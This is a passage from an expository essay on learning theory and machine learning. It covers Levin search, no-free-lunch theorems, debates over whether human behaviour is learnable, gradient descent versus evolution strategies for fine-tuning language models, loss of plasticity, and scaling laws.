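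If some program of l bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin search takes about 2ˡ × t steps, even if nobody knows beforehand which program it is or how long it will run. Levin search can therefore find any such solution, but it can take too long to be practical. The table assumes that the successful program needs 1,000 steps and that the computer performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the successful program | Steps in the search | Time |
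|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A hundred bits will store about a dozen characters of plain text, so very few useful programs are that short.

Each bit of the program that the searcher knows in advance halves the search time. If the searcher knows 40 bits of the 60-bit program, only 20 are left to find, and the search shrinks from 37,000 years to about a second. Doubling the computer's speed also halves the time, so a computer a thousand times faster helps only as much as knowing about ten more bits. The knowledge can also come from the programming language. If the language has a 5-bit name for a routine that would otherwise take 30 bits to write out, every program that uses the routine once is 25 bits shorter, and the search for it is about 33 million times faster.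 Animals may inherit such knowledge, and engineers may build it in.

Levin also proved that no other method for these problems is faster by more than a fixed factor. Suppose a 1,000-bit program factors large numbers quickly. Levin search will take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, times as long, but this factor stays the same as the numbers get longer. Mathematicians who study how running time grows with the size of a problem ignore fixed factors, so they treat the two methods as equally good, even though a factor this large makes Levin search impractical.

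### The price of starting with nothing

Levin search gives no credit for a program that is nearly right. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, estimated what happens when a search does. Raj argues that no learning algorithm is both universal and efficient. An agent has to start with certain information about its environment, which Raj calls microconcepts, and it can acquire missing ones only by slow, evolution-like trial and error. He presents these claims as hypotheses.

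Raj considers an agent that could learn as much in 25 years as an average person does. He supposes that the smallest such agent takes 400 million bits to write down, because estimates of the useful information in the human genome range from 200 to 800 million bits. Guessing all those bits at once would take something like 2 to the power of 400 million tries. Raj instead assumes that every imperfect agent has a better one within 30 bits of it. Evolution can then try all 2³⁰ changes, about a billion, keep the best agent and repeat, reaching the goal after about 13 million generations. If a billion agents can live at once and more capable agents take longer to test, up to 25 years each, this takes 170 million years.

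This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the nearest improvement is 30 bits away. If it were 60 bits away, the same billion agents would need about 10¹⁷ years. Step size mattered in the same way for the phrase from *Hamlet*, where testing small blocks made an impossible search easy. Nobody knows the right number of bits for intelligence, or whether a single number can sensibly describe the problem.

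Raj also considers only learners that receive no outside help, such as labelled examples. A child with parents and a language model trained on a library of text both receive much information that other people discovered. The estimate therefore applies to a learner that must discover everything by itself, which most engineers don't need a learning rule to do.

### No free lunch

A forager finds three mushrooms, learns whether the first two are edible (E) or poisonous (P), and must predict the third. There are eight possible combinations of labels for the three mushrooms. The table compares a rule that gives the third mushroom the same label as the first with a rule that gives it the opposite label.

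| First (known) | Second (known) | Third (unknown) | "Same as the first" | "Opposite of the first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | E | right | wrong |
| E | E | P | wrong | right |
| E | P | E | right | wrong |
| E | P | P | wrong | right |
| P | E | E | wrong | right |
| P | E | P | right | wrong |
| P | P | E | wrong | right |
| P | P | P | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule can do better. Whatever the forager has learned about the first two mushrooms, exactly two cases fit, and they differ only in the third mushroom, so any prediction about it is right in one case and wrong in the other.

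David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning rules do equally well on examples they have not seen, when performance is averaged equally over all possible ways of labelling the examples. On this average, a rule that ignores its data does as well as any other. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems, and they seem to rule out a general learner of any sort, simple or complicated.

The theorem depends on counting all cases equally. Suppose that mushrooms growing together are usually of one kind, so that EEE and PPP each occur 45 per cent of the time and the other six cases share the remaining 10 per cent. "Same as the first" is then right about 93 per cent of the time, and the opposite rule about 7 per cent. A forager who uses the first rule does better because its inductive bias fits the woods.

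Micah Goldblum and colleagues make this reply for machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and almost all possible data are about as complex as they can be. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Averaging equally over all problems therefore means averaging almost entirely over noise, which nobody expects a learner to predict. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are much simpler and share a lot of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit them well. If so, a general preference for simple answers may be enough, without a learner designed for each problem.

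This seems a convincing answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show that learning will be feasible with limited computation. A short program can encrypt messages so well that nobody can find the pattern in a reasonable time. The encrypted text is simple by Kolmogorov's measure, and Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn to predict it, but a practical learner might do no better than guessing.

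The word "general" needs a restriction too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that the average score an agent is guaranteed on any mixture of tasks equals its score on its worst task. Suppose an agent scores 99 per cent on 999 tasks and zero on one more. Its guaranteed score is zero, because the mixture might consist entirely of the task it fails. A claim that an agent is generally intelligent therefore has to specify which tasks count and how often each comes up. Restricting the claim to tasks that people can do specifies which tasks count, but not how often each comes up.

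### Whether people can be computed

Solomonoff's and Levin's guarantees assume that some program produces the right answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) denies this for human intelligence, on the grounds that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems involved. The essay also sets out the standard reply that brains are physical systems and computers can in principle simulate any physical system, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. The strongest form of the reply relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, an unproved claim about physics.

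A machine can match a person's competence without modelling the person. DeepMind built AlphaZero without equations for how a grandmaster thinks. So even if no adequate mathematical model of the brain is possible, it does not follow that no program could perform as well as a person.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that cognition is a form of computation but claim to prove that learning it from data is intractable. A problem of size n is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

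Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer:

- Human behaviour comes from a computation, so at least one suitable program exists.
- The data are pairs, each with a situation (a string of n bits) and something a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw such pairs repeatedly, and they contain no errors or bias.
- Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The resulting program must fit into a given amount of memory, and the programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks or something equivalent.
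- The method needs only a small chance of success, and the program needs to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance. If a quarter of all possible behaviours suit each situation, chance is 25 per cent. For situations of 1,000 bits, 25.0001 per cent could be enough.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of strings labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a small, fast program labels every string correctly or no program that small does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that determining which is true is intractable.

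Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it several times on the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best program clearly beat chance, we would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". This would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so such a method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles human thought in loose tests but fails in rigorous ones. They add that dividing the mind into parts won't help, because if engineers could quickly learn and reassemble the parts, they would have a quick method for the whole.

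Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses the same symbol for two things. In the story about Ingenia, the symbol stands for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it stands for any distribution a computer can sample quickly. Solving Hirahara's puzzle takes a method that works on all such distributions, including very strange ones, whereas Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

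Guerzhoy argues that if the proof were sound, it would work equally well with human behaviour replaced by recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that a neural network learned to classify successfully in 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Similarly, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but easy when each condition involves only two variables.

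A defender could answer that people can follow almost any algorithm, including encryption, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. They use pen and paper instead, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. Nobody can learn to predict encrypted messages from data that leave out the secret key, but that failure is uninteresting. The defender would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters.

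The objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. Even if every fast learner fails on some distribution, just as every rule about mushrooms fails in half the cases, it does not follow that every fast learner fails on human behaviour. Ingenia's first assumption implies that at least one fast "learner" must succeed, a machine that prints the suitable program without looking at any data. This is not a practical method, since somebody would need to know the whole program already, but it shows that the difficulty of learning a particular thing depends on what the learner starts with, as it does in Levin search. A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to allow for learners whose biases happen to suit it.

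Guerzhoy hasn't proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he doesn't claim to. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original article, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered it in print. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Intractability proofs of this kind assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though a computer can check their solutions quickly. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. Yet a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here.

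The argument from evolution is weaker than the objection to the proof. Intractability is about how quickly the required resources grow as problems get larger, so one success at one size doesn't refute it. Evolution also ran across a whole planet for billions of years, and it did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Its success makes it hard to believe that no physical process could produce intelligence with finite resources, but van Rooij and colleagues were writing about what engineers can do with data.

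### What remains for experiment

With unlimited time, Levin search finds any checkable solution that some program can produce, which supports Minsky's concession about blind search. Memory, planning and built-in knowledge can only reduce the computation it needs, not increase the range of solutions it can find. The guarantee does not cover situations like the two doors, where the learner gets one attempt. It also does not apply to gradient descent, which can find only what its fixed network can compute. An addition that only speeds up Levin search might therefore let a neural network find solutions it otherwise could not.

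No theorem so far shows that a simple rule must need too much data or computation to be practical. The amount it needs depends on how much information the learner lacks, whether partial success earns credit, and how well the learner's biases fit the world, all of which researchers have to measure. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments against language models, including some that sound like claims of impossibility, are about whether a network can learn the task from a feasible amount of data. He reads Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world this way. Large enough networks can probably represent such a model, so the open question is whether training on text will produce one.

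## Gradient descent and the problem of assigning credit

When a network gives a wrong answer, any of its parameters may have contributed, and a large network has billions. The problem of determining which ones a learning rule should change, and in which direction, is called credit assignment. One solution is to change a parameter slightly and measure how the error changes. Gradient descent gets the same information much faster.

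### From trials to gradients

Minsky described hill-climbing for a "black-box" machine with several adjustable inputs and one output to maximise. Nobody has a formula for the output, so the searcher raises one input a little, notes the effect, puts it back and does the same with each of the others. Together, the effects give the direction of steepest ascent, or gradient. The searcher moves a short way in that direction and starts again. The same method can train a network, except that the goal is to minimise the error. For the lamp network, one evaluation means running the network on all four switch positions and adding up the errors. Each estimate of the gradient needs one evaluation of the current setting and one for each of the nine parameters, which makes ten in all, or n + 1 for n parameters.

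The searcher can also change every parameter at once. Minsky pictured a row of units, each of which "jitters" its own parameter at random and correlates the jitter with the shared output. If the output tends to rise when the parameter is a little higher, the unit slowly raises the parameter. He thought this usually worked better than testing the parameters in turn. But the other jitters also affect the output, so each unit's estimate is noisy. With n parameters, the squared size of the noise in the estimated gradient after N trials is about n/N times that of the gradient itself, so the noise is larger than the gradient until N reaches about n.

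Because we know exactly how a network computes its output, backpropagation can calculate how changing each weight would affect the error without trying the change. In a chain of two units, for example, the first multiplies an input of 1 by the weight w₁ = 2 and passes on h = 2. The second multiplies h by w₂ = 3 and outputs y = 6. The right answer is 5, so the squared error is 1.

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards:

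- As y rises, the error (y − 5)² rises at the rate 2(y − 5) = 2.
- As w₂ rises, y rises at the rate h = 2, so the error rises at the rate 2 × 2 = 4.
- As h rises, y rises at the rate w₂ = 3, so the error rises at the rate 2 × 3 = 6.
- As w₁ rises, h rises at the rate 1, so the error rises at the rate 6 × 1 = 6.

Lowering each weight by a hundredth of its rate gives w₁ = 1.94 and w₂ = 2.96. The output falls to about 5.74 and the error to about 0.55.

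Changing each weight slightly and measuring the error would have given the same rates. Raising w₁ by 0.01, for example, raises the error by about 0.06. Working backwards saves computation by reusing results, since the rate for y is used to calculate the rates for both weights. In a deep network, each layer's rates are calculated from those of the layer after it, so a single backward pass gives all of them. That pass takes roughly as much computation as running the network forwards twice.

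| Method | Cost of one step, in evaluations | Lamp network (9 parameters) | A billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one parameter at a time | n + 1 | 10 | 1,000,000,001 |
| Jittering all parameters until the noise is no larger than the gradient | About n | About 10 | About a billion |
| Backpropagation | About 3 | About 3 | About 3 |

Minsky wrote that the great virtue of hill-climbing is that the effort of finding the gradient grows only linearly with the number of parameters, as in the first row. Trying ten values of each of n parameters in all combinations would take 10ⁿ evaluations, or a billion for the lamp network. Backpropagation removes even the factor of n. A training run that takes a month with backpropagation would take nearly 28 million years if the same computers had to test a billion parameters one at a time.

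All three methods are still doing the same local search, since with small enough changes they move in the same direction and pass through the same settings. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for random jitter. It shows that if the jitter shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of parameters, the average update approaches the true gradient, provided the error is smooth near the current setting. This also makes gradient descent and blind variation less distinct than Simonton's definitions do, because each jitter is blind, yet the average of enough of them, weighted by how well they did, approximates a gradient descent step.

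### Credit over time

A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw after dozens of moves, each the result of many smaller decisions. Minsky quotes Allen Newell's doubt that the result alone contains enough information "to permit any learning at all over available time scales". Backpropagation can trace an error back through a network because every step inside is a known, smooth function, but it can't trace a lost game back through an opponent's replies, so it doesn't solve this problem by itself.

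Newell proposed breaking the game into subgoals and rewarding each one separately. Minsky also sketched a device that learns which signals tend to come before a reward and then produces rewards when they appear, so the learner would no longer have to wait for the end of the game. He saw the danger that the learner's values could drift, since it would be rewarding itself for things that had merely been associated with success in the past.

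The same difficulty arises when language models are trained using a program that marks only their final answers. The most common reinforcement learning methods for them are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several answers to one question, compares their scores, and makes every piece of text in the better answers more likely, including pieces that did not help. Training can separate the useful steps from the rest only by averaging over many answers. Both methods use backpropagation to calculate how each parameter affects the probability of the text, but they still estimate which text deserved the credit by trial and error.

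### Mesas

Minsky thought that on really difficult problems, hill-climbing has more trouble finding any significant peak than escaping a low one, which many people supposed was its main weakness. A small change to a parameter usually makes either no difference or a large one, so the landscape consists mostly of flat regions, which he called mesas. A searcher taking small steps on a mesa wanders without learning anything. A test that scores only the complete phrase from *Hamlet* creates such a landscape.

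Backpropagation's speed doesn't help on a flat region of the loss surface, where the gradient it computes is zero. Even so, large networks avoid getting stuck in such regions often enough to have become the dominant approach in the field.

One reason is that engineers choose measures of error that respond to small changes in the weights. Suppose the lamp network outputs 0.30 when the lamp should be on, and a small change to one weight raises this to 0.31. The squared error falls from 0.49 to about 0.476, but the number of correct cases stays the same, so only a learner scored on squared error gets a signal that the change helped. Pretraining has the same advantage on a huge scale. A language model that raises the probability of the right next word from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent has made measurable progress, even though its best guess is still wrong.

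Having more parameters probably also helps against false peaks, because there are more combinations of small changes that might reduce the error. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that in networks with many parameters, most points where the gradient vanishes still have some direction that reduces the error. This has little bearing on flat regions.

If a model is rewarded only for correct answers and never gives one, its score stays the same whatever it changes, so there is again no slope to follow. Pretraining seems to overcome this problem. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) shows how, using a small network that predicted the next value of a curve. Gan and Isola tested whether any of 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of the network could continue a particular straight line.

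Without pretraining, the perturbations hardly changed the network's output, and none brought it close to the line. After pretraining on waves, lines, sawtooths and other shapes, the copies continued the curve in many different ways, and some fitted well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, and the perturbations did not improve it. The untrained network was somewhere very like Minsky's mesa, and varied pretraining had moved it to a place where small changes had different and sometimes useful effects.

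### Learning without the gradient

If gradient descent is only a faster way to search locally, engineers should be able to do without it when they can run enough trials. Evolution strategies test this using Minsky's jitter with N trials per step. A program makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise to each, scores them all, and moves the original towards the noise that scored well. In symbols, θ becomes θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where θ stands for all the parameters, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how far that copy's score was above or below average, and α sets the size of the step.

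*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used the method to fine-tune, or further train, seven pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Each step used a population of only 30.

Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two versions of GRPO, with the same number of trial answers. They raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while PPO and GRPO got it no higher than 0.5 per cent, presumably because the model so rarely produced a right answer to learn from.

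Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage partly by credit assignment. Reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every piece of text, then must work out which of hundreds of choices mattered. A perturbed copy makes no random choices as it writes, so its whole answer depends on one draw of noise. The drawback is that this draw has billions of components. They cite an earlier theoretical analysis in which the difficulty of searching parameters grew with the square of their number, which would make the method unworkable for a language model.

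A population of 30 is very small for a model with a billion parameters. Noise from so few trials should leave the estimated direction almost at right angles to the true gradient, since the cosine of the angle between them is only about √(30/10⁹), or 0.0002. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with a few million parameters or fewer. The small population probably works because few directions matter. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) points to evidence that the error surface in fine-tuning curves in only a small number of directions, so most of the noise has no effect on the task. Gan and Isola cite a more extreme result, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters.

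Gan and Isola went further and dropped the sequence of steps. Their program tries up to several thousand random variations of the pretrained parameters, keeps the best 50 or so, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation. With 2,000 variations, a model of 7 billion parameters reached 70 per cent on Countdown after 3.2 minutes on a large cluster.

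These results should be discounted somewhat, because voting accounts for much of the success. When the other methods also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79 per cent with the same model on the same task. Much of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, one model gained 19.0 points by putting answers it could already find into the required format, and 12.3 points by solving problems it had previously got wrong. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 guesses each, and tested the best 20 guesses on new questions. Some still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only about a fifth did. The others had presumably scored well by chance on the questions used to choose them.

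Other researchers have also found less of an advantage for evolution strategies. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained with evolution strategies scored within 3 or 4 points of GRPO on four reasoning tasks, including Countdown, but did not clearly beat it. The models also lost other abilities. One would expect this if most of the noise has no effect on the task being scored, because the same noise may well affect other tasks. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to overfitting, since the earlier experiments trained on only a few hundred examples. With suitable training settings, the models kept most of their other abilities even though they changed a great deal internally.

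All these models had already been pretrained with backpropagation. Training from scratch is the more important test of whether the gradient is essential, and there Gan and Isola's guessing had accuracy close to zero at every model size. It also failed to improve a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a very small language model, with six layers of 256 units, from scratch with evolution strategies. They used populations of up to 1,048,576 copies of the model. This normally takes too much computation, because every copy needs its own noise for every weight. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows needs almost 17 million random numbers per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, needs only 8,192, because it draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and fills the table by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL,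 Unrolled*, calculated that for a table this wide, under a simplifying assumption, the shortcut adds less than 0.1 per cent to the sampling noise.

The small model, trained by evolution, predicted text with an error of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a model that Sarkar and colleagues trained with backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. This doesn't show that evolution is the better learning rule, because the two models had different architectures and the comparison model used the plainest form of gradient descent, which engineers seldom use for language models. Evolution also took about 180 times as many processor-hours, and it did much worse with a population of two.

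The experiment also shows that evolution strategies can train architectures that ordinary backpropagation can't, although they require more computation. The evolved model stored its weights as small whole numbers and relied on clipping large values where other networks use smooth functions, so it had no useful gradient.

Fine-tuning with evolution strategies now takes almost no more computation than fine-tuning with gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy called EGGROLL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 35 per cent on Countdown. GRPO, which uses gradients, reached 23 per cent with the same hardware and time. They chose a type of model that needs little memory so that a thousand copies could run at once. On models of the more usual type, the two methods did about equally well. Kaya and Hashemi then halved the number of evaluations for each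 direction of noise. Given the same amount of time, their version beat EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and never did significantly worse.

The gradient's advantage seems to be that it saves computation, and the amount saved depends on where the search begins. Near a well-pretrained model, several crude methods work about as well as backpropagation. Far from one, backpropagation reduced the computation needed for a tiny model by a factor of 180, and nobody has shown that evolution could pretrain a large model with a practical amount of computation.

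### When gradient descent stops learning

A local search such as gradient descent can also leave a network in a worse position to learn later tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in succession. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training pictures. ImageNet supplied 1,000 kinds of object, which gives about half a million possible pairs. The tasks did not become harder on average, so any decline in performance had to come from the network.

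On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. The test measured only how well the networks learned each new task, so this decline is different from forgetting old ones. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, even though the task had not changed.

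Many units in the networks had become almost permanently inactive. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every input, small changes to the weights that feed it don't affect the error. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and more training won't revive the unit.

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a little random variation to gradient descent. After each gradient step, the algorithm estimates how useful each unit is from the strength of its output and of its outgoing connections. Occasionally it gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it doesn't replace the unit again until it has had time to learn. In one network with 512 units in its last layer, the algorithm replaced about one of those units every 200 updates. The networks kept their ability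 to learn throughout the experiments.

Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is not enough, and that sustained learning needs a random component. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. On the picture pairs, a simple penalty on large weights also preserved the ability to learn over at least 5,000 tasks, with no random resets. The penalty did less well in a test that added new classes of picture five at a time. The standard network in that test already had a small penalty, but it still ended up 5 per cent less accurate than a network retrained from the beginning, a gap that random resets removed.

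These experiments used networks much smaller than today's language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained the models on 5 billion pieces of text in each of eight languages, repeating the cycle for up to 48 rounds. After each round, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

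All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest declined after the first round, while one with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. Doubling a model's size delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8. If the trend holds up to a billion parameters, a model of that size would start to decline after 1.8 trillion pieces of text, close to the point at which other researchers found such models harder to fine-tune. The effect was small, at least over the training lengths tested, and much milder than the walking robot's collapse.

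Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together, so constant change of language was not the cause. Inactive units can't be the whole explanation either. In one model with 53 million parameters, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but in the model with 12 million, which declined more severely, the share of inactive units stopped growing early on. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause, and they did not test whether resetting units would help.

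Compared with the number of trials needed, loss of plasticity is better evidence that a simple learning rule can need an additional mechanism. A freshly initialised copy of the same network could learn the 2,000th task well, so the architecture allows a solution, but gradient descent can no longer find it from the weights left by earlier training. Random resets or a penalty on large weights can therefore help a network keep learning new tasks. Most language models avoid the problem for now because their developers stop training them before release.

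### Do brains use backpropagation?

Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same connections, with the same strengths, that carried the signals forwards. Most synapses, the junctions between brain cells, carry signals in only one direction. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that backpropagation was therefore unrealistic as an account of the brain.

A brain could instead make small random changes to its synapses and broadcast a single signal of success, as in Minsky's row of units. Dopamine carries something like a reward signal to large areas of the brain. But a human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so at one trial per second, reducing the noise in the estimated gradient to the size of the gradient itself would take about three million years.

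A network may be able to get most of the benefit of backpropagation without its least brain-like feature, the need for feedback connections to copy the strengths of the forward ones. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn when errors travel back through separate connections with fixed random strengths, because the forward connections gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. Two years later, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and several similar methods did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly closed the gap by letting the feedback connections learn too.

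Neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains do this. Marblestone and his co-authors expect that brains have some efficient way of assigning credit. The arithmetic supports this, unless evolution has prepared the brain as pretraining prepares a language model. In that case, only a few directions of change might matter, and crude trial and error could be enough for much of what an animal learns in its lifetime.

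## Scale and architecture

Engineers were training networks by backpropagation in the 1980s, with modest results. The rule has changed little since then, but training now uses far more computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If this growth explains most of the progress, the simple rule may have lacked only computation, but if better architectures explain it, the rule was not enough on its own.

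### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Richard Sutton (2019), who also worked on "Reward is enough", argued that general methods that can use increasing computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

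Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. That is nearly true over the few years of a typical project, and building in knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way. He advised researchers to build in only methods that can find knowledge, and he thought search and learning were the most important of these.

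The scaling hypothesis goes further than Sutton's history. It holds that researchers already have a general enough learner, and that most of the remaining progress will come from more computation, more data and bigger networks. Someone could accept Sutton's history and still think that some essential general method is missing.

Minsky expected little from faster hardware alone, because a computer a thousand times faster can look only a few steps further in an exhaustive search. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second, or some 4 × 10¹⁰ in three minutes. That is a tiny fraction of the 10¹²⁰ move choices in Minsky's exhaustive search, and Deep Blue could win only because its designers used a much better search method. Once such a program finds a reply that refutes a move, for example, it stops examining other replies to that move. At best, this lets it look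 twice as far ahead with the same computation. The designers also built a great deal of chess knowledge into how Deep Blue scored positions.

Search and learning methods are human designs too, and better ones can improve performance as much as faster computers do. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a review by Katja Grace of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields. In many of them, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware. Grace warned that these figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to measure the problems on which progress is fast. Still, they suggest that progress in chess depended on ideas as well as hardware, so Sutton's lesson is better understood as advice about which ideas will last.

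The line between a general method and built-in knowledge isn't sharp. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A convolutional network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Convolution thus builds in some knowledge about pictures, though it is very general. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared vision networks with recordings from primate brains. Fully convolutional networks resembled the brain fairly well even before training, while more flexible designs needed much more data to match them. With enough data, most of the difference disappeared. Sutton would predict this, although a network that resembles a brain isn't necessarily good at seeing.

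### Three ways to improve a scaling law

When engineers train networks of one design at many sizes, the error usually falls along a smooth curve as computation increases. A common formula for the curve is

L = E + A × C⁻ᵃ.

L is the loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. C is the computation spent on training, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The other term is the part that computation can remove. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

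Loss falls steadily along such a curve, but even modest reductions take large increases in computation. If a is 0.05, doubling the computation removes only about 3.4 per cent of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, obtained an exponent of 0.093, and they cite another group's figure of 0.154 for different text, divided into pieces differently. Halving the removable loss would take about 1,700 times the computation with the first exponent and about 90 times with the second.

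An improvement can change A, a or E, with very different consequences. If a better training method cuts A by 10 per cent while a stays at 0.05, the old method needs about 8 times as much computation (0.9⁻²⁰) to match it. This factor is the same at every scale, from a student with one processor to the largest company.

Now suppose that a new architecture leaves A unchanged but raises a from 0.05 to 0.055. It can match what the old architecture does with C operations by using only C raised to the power 0.05/0.055. This reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 66 when C is 10²⁰ and about 150 when C is 10²⁴, so the improvement helps more when more computation is available.

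Changes to A and a affect how much computation it takes to reach a given loss. With unlimited computation, they make no difference, because the removable loss goes to zero anyway. Only a lower E lowers the limit. For example, if a network receives only the previous word of a text, and that word is "is", it can't determine whether the next word should be "Paris" or "Tuesday", however much it trains. A network that receives the whole page has a lower E.

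The numbers are illustrative, and the ones for a are especially sensitive to the assumption that the two architectures would perform equally well at C = 1, which nobody can test. If the curves crossed at 10¹⁵ operations instead, the new architecture would save less than a factor of 3 at 10²⁰. In experiments with fewer than 10¹⁵ operations, it would look worse than the old one, and researchers might reasonably abandon it.

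### The transformer and its predecessor

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what came before. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can instead draw directly on every earlier piece within a certain length, and learns which ones matter for predicting the next.

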